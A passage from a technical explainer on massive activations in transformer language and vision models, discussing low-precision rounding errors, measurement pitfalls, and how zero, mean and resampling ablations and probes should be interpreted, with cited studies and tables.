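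LLaMA2-13B is less clear-cut. Its largest activation averages −1,277.5 with a standard deviation of 14.6. At that size, adjacent representable numbers are 1 apart in FP16 and 8 apart in BF16. FP16 still resolves the variation well, but in BF16 the range within two standard deviations of the mean would contain only about seven representable numbers, so the exact value would carry little information.

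### Does finite precision explain why outliers sit on the axes?

Even if rounding doesn't make the values constant, it might explain which coordinates they appear in. Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein suggested that networks keep large and small features in separate coordinates because adding numbers of very different sizes loses precision.

The token with a vector length of about 3,044 shows how a network might benefit from concentrating huge values in a few coordinates. Rounding erases small additions only in the two coordinates that hold its huge values. After a random rotation, the coordinates have a standard deviation of about 48, and nearly a fifth of them exceed 64 in magnitude. The gap between BF16 values there is at least 0.5, so adding 0.2 to any of those coordinates has no effect.

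Elhage and colleagues tested this hypothesis in their 2023 study of privileged bases. Their transformer had a residual stream of width 1,280, and in a typical layer, 20 to 60 dimensions had at least one activation greater than 6 in magnitude.

The researchers first ruled out a simpler explanation, that LayerNorm caused the heavy-tailed activations. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor. Both operations depend on the choice of axes. The researchers removed the subtraction and replaced the separate factors with a single one, which leaves a form of RMSNorm that treats all directions alike. The new model predicted text as well as the original, and its activations were at least as heavy-tailed.

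The change also made it possible to rotate a trained model without changing its function. For a rotation matrix *R*, a matrix *W* that reads from the residual stream becomes *WR*ᵀ, and a matrix *V* that writes to it becomes *RV*. The stream now holds *R***h** instead of **h**, and every block receives the same input as before:

$$(WR^{\top})(R\mathbf{h}) = W\mathbf{h}$$

If the original axes protected the calculation from rounding errors, the rotated model should predict worse. The original model's test loss was about 3.02 nats (a unit of prediction error). Random rotations raised it on average by much less than the difference between two training runs with different random seeds. So the finished model didn't need its outliers to lie on the axes.

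Precision might still have mattered during training, when the gradients (the numbers the optimiser uses to update each weight) also span many orders of magnitude. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks. In the "shared rotation" model, every block used the same rotation, so all blocks computed in one set of axes and the stream used another. In the "independent rotations" model, each read from the stream and each write to it had its own rotation. Both models learned as well as the original.

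The residual streams of the model with a shared rotation and the model with independent rotations both had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3, the value for Gaussian coordinates. The researchers also measured the activations after rotation, just before they entered the feed-forward blocks. There, the tails were about as heavy as in the original model when the rotation was shared, but only small tails remained with independent rotations, mostly in early layers.

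The outliers lined up with the axes in which the blocks stored their weights, and only when all blocks shared those axes. This is strong evidence against the precision hypothesis. The additions that lose small numbers to rounding take place in the residual stream, so if rounding had driven the alignment, the outliers should have lined up with the stream's axes.

That left the optimiser as the most likely cause. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Suppose the first gradient for two weights is (1, 0). With step size η, Adam moves the first weight by η and leaves the second unchanged. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes (0.71, 0.71). Adam now moves both coordinates by η, which is a step in the same direction but 1.41 times as long. Plain gradient descent would take the same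 step in either case.

Elhage and colleagues provisionally blamed Adam after ruling out other explanations, but said that an unidentified mechanism might also be involved. They did not run follow-up experiments, though later researchers tested Adam's role directly by changing the optimiser. The original results also concern the direction of large vectors more than their length, so they don't explain why a few tokens have enormous vectors.

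### Real outliers that break the arithmetic

A genuine extreme activation can also cause a numerical failure. In *What Input Resolution Is Required for Bird Species Identification*, Nishikawa (2026) wanted to run large vision transformers on a small computer at a wind farm to recognise birds of prey. The largest activation in the last three blocks and output layer of DINOv2-L, an image model with about 300 million weights, was 356,409, which is 5.4 times the largest value FP16 can represent (65,504). The largest in the three blocks before those was 87.

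The FP16 version of the model gave identical outputs for 1,881 of 1,882 test images. Its accuracy was 12%, worse than random guessing among six species. In FP32, the same model on the same device chose the same species as the reference version for every image. Keeping only the last part of the network in FP32 restored normal accuracy. The constant output was therefore an artefact of FP16, while the value of 356,409 was real.

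The failed version looked normal from outside. Its data types and memory formats were correct, and it ran in 8.0 milliseconds, half the working version's 16.0. Nishikawa recommends checking that the output changes when the input changes, and looking for the maximum inside each part of the network, because it may not appear at the boundaries.

### Rounding errors that create large activations

In DINOv2-L the outliers appeared before the numerical failure. During training, a rounding error in the gradient can come first and change the weights, which then produce large activations.

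Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, traced a training failure in a 12-layer GPT-2 model. The model was trained in BF16 with FlashAttention, a widely used program that computes attention with little memory. It learned normally for several thousand steps before its loss exploded. Switching to standard attention in layer 2 alone prevented the explosion, and so did computing FlashAttention's output in FP32 while leaving the other operations in BF16.

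The error arose in a softmax step that should be harmless. Before taking exponentials, softmax subtracts the highest score in each row, giving the token with that score a provisional weight of exactly 1. If several tokens tie, the program adds their values at full size. In the coordinates that caused trouble, these values were mostly negative, and their sums tended to round downwards. In one example, −4.704 became −4.719. Errors of the same sign then accumulated over tokens and training steps because they pushed the model's parameters in similar directions. Qiu and Yao point out that attention sinks make this more likely, because their high scores often produce weights of exactly 1. They studied one failure in one kind of model, and say that other architectures and larger models need separate investigation.

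A longer experiment shows that such an error can degrade training without a visible crash. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention*, trained a model with 450 million weights on 50 billion tokens using FlashAttention-3. No activation overflowed, but after about 25 billion tokens the size of the gradient began to grow, eventually a thousandfold. The final loss was 0.2 nats higher than in a matched run that computed attention in FP32.

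To find the source, the researchers froze the model at 33.6 billion tokens and recomputed the attention gradients of two layers in FP32, keeping every attention output bit-for-bit identical. The median gradient norm of the whole model fell from 5,354 to 18, so nearly all of the original gradient was numerical error.

Part of the error came from the saved attention output, as in the GPT-2 case. The rest came from rounding the gradients of the attention scores. In exact arithmetic, the score gradients for one query add up to zero, so adding the same vector to all keys can't affect the query's gradient. Rounding breaks this balance. In an example with four keys, Chen and colleagues set the score gradients to

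$$\left(1+\tfrac{3}{1024},\;-1,\;-\tfrac{3}{1024},\;0\right)$$

BF16 values just above 1 are 1/128 apart, so the first entry rounds to 1 and the sum becomes −3/1024 instead of 0. The first coordinate of all four keys is 65,536, and the attention scale is 1/8. The first coordinate of the query gradient should be 0, but the calculation gives −3/1024 × 65,536/8 = −24.

Larger keys increase this error, and the error drives the model towards larger keys and scores. At 33.6 billion tokens, the typical score in layer 11 was about 51,000 in the FlashAttention-3 run and 7 in the FP32 run. The researchers measured both with exact FP32 attention, so the large scores were real properties of the trained weights. Recomputing a finished model in higher precision would therefore reproduce these extreme values without revealing their numerical origin, which can only be found by comparison with the matched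 FP32 training run.

Repairing the saved output stopped the gradient from growing, but layer 11 still reached scores of about 49,000. Scores stayed small only when Chen and colleagues corrected the score gradients as well. When they tried Qiu and Yao's remedy, which lowers tied scores so that no provisional weight equals 1, it pushed many weights so close to zero that the output became mostly rounding error, and they stopped the run at 13.2 billion tokens. Qiu and Yao had used it to train GPT-2 successfully for 600,000 steps, so whether it works seems to depend on how large the scores become.

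These matched runs used a single random seed and an unusual architecture without query-key normalisation, a common way to limit attention scores. In ordinary transformers with 102 million weights, the same researchers found little numerical error even when training became unstable. At one peak the gradient norm was 4,914 in BF16 and 4,989 in FP32, which shows that an exploding gradient can be computed accurately.

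### Faults in the measurement

The size of an activation also depends on where the researcher records it. Sun and colleagues recorded the residual stream after each addition, before the next block normalises it. RMSNorm turns the value of 2,622, in a vector of length 3,044 and width 4,096, into about 55. The median coordinate of an ordinary token becomes about 0.67, so the ratio falls from 13,000 to roughly 80. Recorded at that point, the same activation would fail both parts of the criterion for massive activations. (The learned factors that follow RMSNorm change the figures again.)

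OSU NLP Group's *Debugging Bird-MAE Activations* describes a case where the choice of recording point mattered. A researcher was training sparse autoencoders on activations from Bird-MAE, a transformer for birdsong. Sparse autoencoders describe each activation vector with a few active units out of many, but here about 80% of the units never became active. The cause was dimension 296 of 1,024. A histogram of 300,000 activation vectors showed that its values were between about 2,550 and 4,625, while the other dimensions mostly stayed between −10 and 10.

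The researcher recorded the residual stream before every layer and found that the value jumped to about 2,200 after the first block. The researcher then recorded the attention and feed-forward outputs separately and traced the jump to the first feed-forward block, where the weights that write to dimension 296 were unusually large. The recording code had worked correctly and the outlier was real. The researcher fixed the autoencoder training by recording after LayerNorm, whose learned factor for that dimension is close to zero.

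The report concludes that the outlier never reaches later layers. That is true of the value itself, but the report overlooks its effect on the other dimensions. LayerNorm divides the whole vector by its standard deviation. A single value of 2,550 raises that standard deviation to about 80, and one of 4,625 raises it to about 145. This shrinks all the other coordinates before the learned factor removes the outlier. Dimension 296 could therefore control the scale of the rest of the vector, and someone who records activations only after LayerNorm would see the change in scale but not its source.

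The scale of an activation can be arbitrary. If one linear layer feeds directly into another, multiplying a row of the first weight matrix by 1,000 and dividing the matching column of the second by 1,000 makes the activation between them 1,000 times larger but leaves the output unchanged. If a model applies RMSNorm to the residual stream before every read, everything written to the stream can also be multiplied by the same constant. RMSNorm removes that constant, apart from the effect of the tiny number that prevents division by zero. LLaMA2-7B could therefore be rescaled to have a largest activation of 2.6 or 2.6 million and still produce the same text.

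Absolute thresholds such as 6.0 or 100 are therefore meaningful only within a particular parameterisation. Rescaling the whole stream does not change ratios to the median, but these ratios still depend on the scale of individual coordinates wherever the network allows that scale to vary freely.

The result also depends on which tokens are recorded. LLaMA2-13B has massive activations only at the first token, so a recording that skips this token will miss them all. A value of 2,622 at one token raises the average of its dimension by 262 over ten tokens, but by only 0.64 over 4,096. Researchers who process several texts at once also pad the shorter ones with extra tokens. Unless they exclude these, the median of a short text may mostly describe padding. Running a few texts alone, without padding, and comparing the values token by token with those from the batch reveals such mistakes.

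### Which checks separate these cases?

The most direct test of the arithmetic is to recompute the network in FP32 with the same weights and input. The two results won't agree exactly, so their difference has to be compared with the expected rounding error. *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (2026) uses the null hypothesis that two versions of a hidden state differ only by rounding, which BF16 limits to 1/256 of the value per operation, or about 10 for a value of 2,622. Errors accumulate over dozens of blocks, so a difference slightly above this limit could still come from rounding. If FP32 gives 2,615, rounding did not create the extreme value, but if it gives 3, something in the 16-bit calculation did. To test a suspicious gradient, the outputs should stay fixed while only the backward calculation changes, as in the 450-million-weight model.

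Rotating or rescaling the network without changing its function tests whether a finding depends on the coordinates. In Llama models, one must first multiply the learned factors of RMSNorm into the weight matrices that follow, because those factors can scale directions differently, while the rest of RMSNorm scales them all equally. Rescaling by a power of two is especially useful because it changes only the exponents, so the results should match exactly. If they differ, some number has left the range of the format. Dividing the 356,409 in DINOv2-L by 8 would give 44,551, which fits in FP16.

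Changing the kernel, the low-level program that performs an operation, can expose an error in one implementation, but different kernels may share the same weakness. Agreement among fast kernels therefore proves little without a high-precision reference. Chen and colleagues gave several attention kernels identical inputs and compared the query gradients with a 64-bit reference. FlashAttention-2 and FlashAttention-3 had the same median error, 7.7 times the size of the correct gradient. NVIDIA's cuDNN and PyTorch's fast kernels also agreed closely with one another, but their error was about 2.2 times the size of the correct gradient. Only PyTorch's slower kernels, which write out the full attention matrix, came within 0.4% of the reference.

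Comparison with a reference model helps to find faults in the recording code, provided that the reference model's activations are normal in the tokens and layers being compared. The Bird-MAE researcher used DINOv3-L as a reference because a histogram of its image-patch activations at layer 14 looked normal. Nishikawa measured values of up to 155,118 in a version of DINOv3-L retrained on birds, and the model failed in FP16. The two results are compatible because the histogram covered only patch tokens at one layer, and a model can have enormous outliers in other tokens or layers.

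## What does ablating the outlier units show?

If an extreme activation persists after recomputation in higher precision, the next step is to ablate it. Researchers overwrite the value while the network is running, let the later layers compute as usual, and measure how much the output changes. This tests whether the output depends on the value, but not whether the value is informative.

### What to write in place of the value

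Ablating an activation means replacing it with another value, and the choice of value affects what the ablation tests. Zero is the most common choice, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for the model.

| Method | What the researcher writes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Does the network need a nonzero value here? |
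| Mean ablation | The activation's average over many inputs | Does the network need this value to vary with the input? |
| Resampling | The activation's value on a different input | Does the network need the value that belongs to this input? |
| Matched control | The same kind of edit, applied to comparable activations | Would any edit of this kind do as much harm? |

Most units have an average activation close to zero, so zero and mean ablation are nearly the same test. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) disabled the five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for a set of school maths problems. Performance fell by 41% with zero ablation and 36% with mean ablation, compared with 6% for five random heads. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) found that the damage from the two methods correlated at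 0.99 or higher in five model families with averages near zero, but at only 0.54 in GPT-2, where averages often differ from zero. Massive activations have averages in the hundreds or thousands, so the two methods can give opposite results for them.

The study of syntactic agreement also shows why ablations need a control. Mean ablation of the 1% of units most sensitive to grammar lowered accuracy by 7.9% on average, but doing the same to random units lowered it by 5.8%. Without the control, the whole drop would have been attributed to the selected units, though most of it came simply from overwriting units.

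Resampling is usually the most damaging way to ablate units. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) overwrote a random half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B. Next-token accuracy fell from 60% to 50% when they used mean values, to 48% with zeros, and to between 18% and 27% with values from random or machine-generated text. They distinguish between the harm of losing information and the harm of pushing the network into states it doesn't normally reach. A resampled value adds a specific but wrong signal. But if a unit is truly constant, resampling it from ordinary text should be as harmless as using its mean, because its value is almost the same in every text.

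### Four values in LLaMA2-7B

Sun and colleagues applied zero ablation, mean ablation and a control to the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B and 13B. They changed the values only in the hidden state where the activations first appear (after layer 2 in the 7B model and layer 4 in the 13B model), then let the rest of the network run normally. They computed the averages for mean ablation from 100 texts, then measured perplexity on three other collections of text and accuracy on five multiple-choice tests.

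| Model | Intervention | Perplexity on WikiText | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | None | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| | Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| | Set to mean | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | None | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| | Set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| | Set to mean | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing at most four activations in LLaMA2-7B, or two in LLaMA2-13B, ruined the model's performance. Random guessing would average about 40% on the five multiple-choice tests, since three offer two answers and the other two mostly offer four. As a control, zeroing the same number of activations of about median size did not reduce performance.

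One would expect this pattern from a functional constant. The trained network depends on the large values specifically, not on just any small set of activations. But erasing how those values vary between texts makes no difference, so the network's predictions don't rely on their exact sizes.

Replacing the activations with their means is a smaller change than it may seem. For example, if a token has the values 2,622 and −1,547, RMSNorm scales them to 55.1 and −32.5 before the next block. Their means, 2,557 and −1,507, give the same result because RMSNorm removes any change in scale that the two values share. In LLaMA2-7B, the two largest activations have the same relative spread across texts, 5.5%, which suggests that they mostly grow and shrink together. RMSNorm may therefore remove their variation before any later block could use it.

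The averages also went into the same positions as the model's original massive activations. The experiment therefore shows that the model doesn't need the exact sizes of these activations, but it leaves open whether the model uses their locations, such as the first full stop.

### How zeroing changes every other coordinate

The zero ablation has a confound that the mean ablation avoids. Take a vector with 4,096 coordinates, of which one is 2,622, another is −1,547 and the rest are near 0.3 in magnitude. Its length before and after zeroing the two large values is

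$$\sqrt{2622^2+1547^2+4094\times 0.3^2}\approx 3044, \qquad \sqrt{4094\times 0.3^2}\approx 19.2$$

Ablating the two outlier units also amplifies the other 4,094 coordinates, because RMSNorm divides each coordinate by the root mean square of the whole vector, which falls when the outliers are removed. An ordinary coordinate of 0.3 becomes 0.006 after normalisation in the intact network and 1.0 after the ablation, about 160 times as much.

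The amplification also makes this token much more sensitive to all later blocks. If a block adds 1 to one of the token's coordinates, the normalised coordinate changes by 0.02 in the intact network but by roughly 3 in the ablated one.

The toy network from the beginning shows how to separate the loss of a large value from the amplification of the rest. The third coordinate of token 1, the 1,000, supplied its key and the fourth supplied its value, so one can compute the two from different versions of the vector:

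| Key from | Value from | Output for token 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Intact vector | Intact vector | 0.12 |
| Zeroed vector | Intact vector | 0.88 |
| Intact vector | Zeroed vector | 1.14 |
| Zeroed vector | Zeroed vector | 1.02 |

In the second row, the token has lost the large number that attracted attention. In the third row, it still attracts attention, but normalisation has raised its value from 0.002 to 1.15. Each change alone does about as much damage as both together, so the total damage doesn't show which one matters. For the same reason, we can't attribute the collapse of LLaMA2-7B to the lost values alone.

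Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations doesn't control for the effect on the normalisation, because removing two coordinates of 0.3 changes the length of the vector by only about one part in a hundred million. A better test would move the 2,622 and the −1,547 to two other coordinates. The length would stay the same and the ordinary coordinates would keep their normalised size, so any damage would come from the large values being in the wrong place.

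In *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, Tuomi (2026) ran a similar test on a different constant. He averaged the residual stream of Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion weights, over many texts and studied the direction of that average. Removing the component along this direction at layer 10 changed the predicted probabilities by a KL divergence of 0.52 (0 means no change), while an equally large edit along a random direction gave 0.022. Because the removal also shortened the vector, Tuomi next moved the component onto another direction and kept the length about the same. The divergence was still 0.48 with a random direction, but only 0.004 with the average direction of layer 18, which nearly coincides with that of layer 10.

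The normalisation therefore did not cause the damage in that experiment. But this component makes up only 33% to 44% of the stream's length, so removing it enlarges the other coordinates by roughly 6% to 11%. Removing massive activations can enlarge them 160-fold, and Tuomi's result doesn't show what happens in that case.

### Earlier ablations of BERT and RoBERTa

Researchers had run similar experiments on outlier dimensions before the term "massive activations" was introduced. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, and several related models. LayerNorm in these models has a learned scaling factor and a learned bias for each dimension. The researchers looked for dimensions in which both were at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half of the layers, and relaxed this rule for two of the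 models. They found two such dimensions in BERT-base, 308 and 381.

Setting a dimension's LayerNorm scaling factor and bias to zero in all 12 layers disables it. This changes 24 of the model's 110 million parameters and forces the coordinate to zero for every token. The intervention partly avoids the normalisation confound. LayerNorm is the last step of each BERT layer, so the coordinate is zeroed after the rescaling. The next attention block therefore reads the other coordinates unchanged, although the following LayerNorm does rescale them.

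Disabling both outlier dimensions raised BERT-base's loss on masked words from 2.30 to 4.53. In RoBERTa, the loss rose from 1.99 to 5.23 with one dimension disabled and to 7.85 with two. (According to the paper's text, disabling 24 parameters caused the almost fourfold increase, but in its results it took 48.) When two random dimensions were disabled instead, the average loss over 1,000 draws was 2.31 for BERT-base and 2.00 for RoBERTa.

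Kovaleva and colleagues also ran a stricter control, disabling the 24 largest LayerNorm biases in BERT-base, wherever they were, together with their scaling factors. That also changes 48 parameters, and the loss rose to 3.42. The size of the biases therefore explains part of the damage, but the rest seems to depend on disabling the same coordinate in layer after layer.

*Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) replicated the result with five separately fine-tuned copies of BERT-base. Removing the two outlier dimensions reduced accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, from 84.5% to 58.4%, while removing two random dimensions left it unchanged. The paper also linked the outlier dimensions to word frequency, which the next section examines.

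However, their definition of an outlier dimension is partly circular. A dimension must have unusually large parameters, and removing it must do at least five times more damage on MNLI than removing others, so outlier dimensions are harmful to remove by definition. Parameter size alone is a less reliable guide to this damage. In another BERT model, Puccetti and colleagues found two dimensions with large parameters, but removing one of them alone did not clearly produce the expected damage.

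Although the fine-tuned network depends on these dimensions, a network can learn the same tasks without them. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled both dimensions before fine-tuning BERT-base instead of afterwards, the model lost only 0.7 to 2.9 points per task.

### Models that survive zeroing

The LLaMA2 experiment covered two closely related language models, though Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in CLIP, an image model. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on 18 language models, 17 of which had massive activations. They used separate averages for the first token and later tokens because the values differ greatly in scale. The table shows some of their results on WikiText, with a beginning-of-text marker as the first token.

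| Model | Perplexity, intact | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 | 30.42 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 102 | 8.05 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
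| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 6.40 |

Replacing the massive activations with their mean does no harm in any row, while zeroing them has effects ranging from none to total collapse. (Owen and colleagues call massive activations "detrimental" when *suppressing* them does harm, which is easy to misread.) The claim that the values are nearly constant therefore holds up well beyond LLaMA2, but not all models need them.

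Zeroing can affect models in the same family very differently. In Gemma 3, it barely affects the versions with 1 billion and 12 billion weights but raises the perplexity of the 4-billion version from 6.9 to 172. Models with gated feed-forward blocks, which multiply two intermediate vectors together, collapse more often, but Phi-4 has these blocks and doesn't collapse. Owen and colleagues found only a weak tendency for models to collapse if their massive activations appear abruptly in the first layers, stay constant and disappear abruptly near the end. Gemma-7B collapses without fitting this pattern.

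The ablation may have been harmless in some models only because it was incomplete. Owen and colleagues zeroed the values at one layer, where they first appeared. In LLaMA2-7B, a single early layer writes nearly the whole value, so one edit removes it permanently. In OPT and Phi-2, the values build up over many layers, so later layers may restore what the edit removed. The edit also disturbs the normalisation less if the value is still fairly small at that layer. Owen and colleagues did not test this explanation, which would require an ablation at every layer.

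Their result for Phi-2 is weak evidence for another reason. The intact model already predicted text poorly, which makes further damage harder to detect. Its perplexity was 64.40 before zeroing, far worse than that of the much smaller GPT-2, and 64.30 after. Owen and colleagues ran Phi-2 on texts of 4,096 tokens, twice the length Microsoft specified for it, which probably explains the poor baseline.

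Tuomi's experiments on Phi-2 suggest that the values matter somewhat. When he set the coordinates that contain massive activations to constants in layer 16, the loss rose by 0.086, or about 9% higher perplexity. He used only 16 sentences, however, and seems to have fixed these coordinates at ordinary tokens too, whereas Owen and colleagues replaced only the massive values.

Mean replacement can also raise perplexity. Without the beginning-of-text marker, it raised Gemma-3-4B's perplexity from 8.47 to 9.00 and Gemma-3-12B's from 14.35 to 14.91. Both models have massive activations at ordinary words such as "polished" and "cold" as well as at the first token, and one average for all later tokens may be a poor substitute at those words.

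### When "set to mean" is another kind of zeroing

Some of the disagreement between studies comes from using the same name for different experiments. Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025), in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, also set massive activations to "the mean", and LLaMA2-13B's perplexity on the C4 text collection rose from 6.4 to 6,469. When Sun and colleagues replaced massive activations with the mean, the same model's perplexity on C4 stayed at 7.22.

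The two results are compatible because the two teams used different averages. Sun and colleagues replaced each activation with its own average over many texts, which is around −1,277 for the largest activation. Raman and colleagues used the average of all the numbers in the same table of activations, which is close to zero, so their "mean" ablation was in effect a zero ablation. In all five models it did about as much damage as zeroing.

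Raman and colleagues also report that removing massive activations does almost no harm if done early enough. A gated feed-forward block computes a wide intermediate vector, then multiplies it by a weight matrix to produce its output, which goes into the residual stream. The researchers compared zeroing the extreme values in the intermediate vector with zeroing them in the output. For LLaMA3.2-3B, perplexity on WikiText rose from 5.6 to 6.2 when they zeroed the intermediate values, and to more than a million when they zeroed the output values. For Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 6.5 to 6.6 and about 72,000, respectively. GPT-2's perplexity hardly changed in either case.

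They conclude that massive activations can no longer form after the earlier edit, which is correct under their definition because it requires a magnitude above 100. But in their measurements for LLaMA3.2-3B, the block's two largest outputs shrank by a factor of about 14, from 328 and −303 to 24.1 and −22.4, and kept the same signs and almost the same ratio to each other.

The two remaining values have a combined length of 33, which may be enough to keep the mechanism working because RMSNorm largely removes differences in overall scale. In a vector with 3,072 coordinates, they would still outweigh all the others together unless the others were typically larger than 0.6 in magnitude. The experiment therefore shows that the model can do without values in the hundreds, but not that it can do without a dominant pair of coordinates at the first token.

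Their control experiments show that the effect of replacing outlier channels depends on which weights are edited. They replaced outlier channels in different weights of LLaMA3.2-3B with averages, and did the same to random channels for comparison. In the learned scaling factors of the normalisation layers, replacing the outliers selected by a cut-off of two standard deviations raised perplexity from 7.8 to 61.9, while replacing random channels raised it only to 8.0. In the matrices that compute queries, keys and values, outlier channels were, if anything, less important than random ones, since replacing them raised perplexity to 11.0, compared with 14.0 for random channels.

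### Redundancy between units and layers

An ablation can also miss a network's dependence on a unit when other units compensate for its loss. In Kovaleva and colleagues' experiments on sentiment classification, disabling dimension 308 lowered BERT-base's score by 0.6 points and disabling 381 lowered it by 3.4, but disabling both lowered it by 20.8, so each dimension could largely compensate for the loss of the other. In GPT-2, disabling one dimension raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, while disabling six raised the perplexity more than 300-fold. Later studies that zeroed a few values at one point in GPT-2 and saw no harm may have missed a dependence for the same reason.

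Normalisation alone can create this effect. In the vector with 2,622 and −1,547, zeroing only the larger value multiplies the ordinary coordinates by about 2, and zeroing only the smaller multiplies them by 1.2. Zeroing both multiplies them by 160. If this amplification causes the damage, removing one value at a time will make each look dispensable.

Layers can compensate for one another too. After Tuomi removed the average direction at layer 6 of Phi-2, the network rebuilt it within about 12 to 16 layers. Removing it at every measured layer from 6 onwards gave a KL divergence of 4.38, compared with 0.52 when it was removed at layer 10 alone. However, joint removal has the drawback of taking the network further from any state it normally reaches.

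### Damage from unnatural states

Zeroing the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B gives the later layers a first-token vector that they never received in training. Part of the collapse may be caused by this unfamiliar input. Mean replacement keeps the vector close to its usual state, so a harmless result from mean replacement is easier to interpret than a harmful result from zeroing.

Unnatural states can also make a result look stronger than it is. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only the components that supposedly produce a prediction and replaced everything else in the network. The prediction survived in 33% of cases when the replacements were zeros, but in only 3% when they were resampled values. Most of what the model writes at a position lowers the predicted token's score, and zeroing removes this effect.

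One way to avoid the problem is to find natural inputs on which the value is missing. In Owen and colleagues' data, Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B have massive activations only if the text starts with the beginning-of-text marker. Removing the marker raises the perplexity of Gemma-2-9B from 6.4 to 123, but zeroing the massive activations with the marker in place raises it only to 7.1. Unless the zeroing was incomplete, most of the increase without the marker must have another cause. The models always saw the marker in training, and leaving it out changes more than one activation.

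Tuomi found a cleaner example for the average direction in Phi-2, one that doesn't require removing the component by hand. When a text repeats a single token, LayerNorm divides by a number 8 to 15 times larger than usual, which almost eliminates the average component from the feed-forward block's input. At layer 24, the typical unit was active at 79% of positions instead of 9%. Removing the component by hand had also made many more units fire, and this example shows that the increase was not just a product of the edit.

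### The choice of metric

How much an ablation appears to harm a model depends on the task used to test it. When Puccetti and colleagues disabled two outlier dimensions in a vision transformer, its accuracy fell from 98.6% to 98.5% at sorting images into 10 classes, but from 92.5% to 84.9% with 100 classes. In BERT-base, disabling dimension 308 lowers the score for judging how similar two sentences are by 23.4 points, while disabling dimension 381 lowers it by 4.4. For judging whether a sentence is grammatical, the losses are 2.2 points for 308 and 22.2 for 381. Testing only one of these tasks would wrongly suggest that one dimension matters more in general.

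Perplexity is hard to interpret once a model has collapsed. Sun and colleagues reported an infinite value for the zeroed LLaMA2-7B, while Owen and colleagues measured between 5,700 and 10,000 on the same three text collections. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so an infinite value may be an overflow. A model that gives every token the same probability has a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size, about 33,000 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. The zeroed Mistral's perplexity was 26 million, which means that it concentrated probability on wrong tokens and did worse than uniform guessing.

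Averaging the loss can obscure an increase concentrated in some of the predictions. When Tuomi removed the average direction at layer 16 of Phi-2, the loss rose by 0.94 where the model had been uncertain about the next token and by only 0.04 where it had been confident. Perplexity can also stay about the same when the predictions change. After he removed the component from a window of eight tokens at layer 6, the predicted probabilities still differed 32 tokens later, but the correct token did not become consistently more or less likely.

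## Does the extreme value carry information about the input or the training data?

Ablation can't measure how much an activation reveals about, say, the position of a token or the topic of a text. The usual measure of this is mutual information. For an activation *A* and a variable of interest *Y*, it is

$$I(A;Y)=\sum_{a,y}p(a,y)\,\log_2\frac{p(a,y)}{p(a)\,p(y)}$$

Here *p*(*a*, *y*) is the probability that the activation has the value *a* while the variable has the value *y*, and *p*(*a*) and *p*(*y*) are the probabilities of each value on its own. If the activation is continuous, one can sort its values into bins first. Mutual information is the average number of bits by which knowing *A* reduces the uncertainty about *Y*, and it is zero if the two are independent. Multiplying an activation by 1,000 doesn't change its mutual information with any variable, so one can't tell how informative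 an activation is from its size.

### Presence and exact value

In LLaMA2-13B, massive activations occur only at the first token. Checking whether a randomly chosen token in a 64-token text has a massive activation therefore shows whether it is the first token, which gives 0.116 bits of information. The amount is small because the answer is "no" for 63 of the 64 tokens. The same check gives 0 bits about the text's topic, because every text has a first token.

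The exact value could still depend on the topic. The largest activation in LLaMA2-7B, for example, has a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141. Suppose half of the texts are about sport and half about politics, and we record only whether the value is above or below the mean.

| | Sport texts above 2,557 | Politics texts above 2,557 | Information about the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
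| Case 2 | 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |

Both cases fit the measured mean and standard deviation. In case 2, the values could average 2,668 for sport and 2,446 for politics, with a standard deviation of 87 within each topic. So a value that varies by only 5% can carry a lot of information. Mean replacement showed that the network's predictions don't depend on the value's exact size, but an outside observer might still learn something from it.

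Researchers rarely compute mutual information directly. They usually train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts *Y* from the activation. If *Y* has two equally common values and the probe is wrong in a fraction *e* of cases, then

$$I(A;Y)\;\ge\;1+e\log_2 e+(1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

An accuracy of 90% guarantees at least 0.53 bits, and an accuracy of 50% guarantees nothing.

### Reading a label from a single dimension

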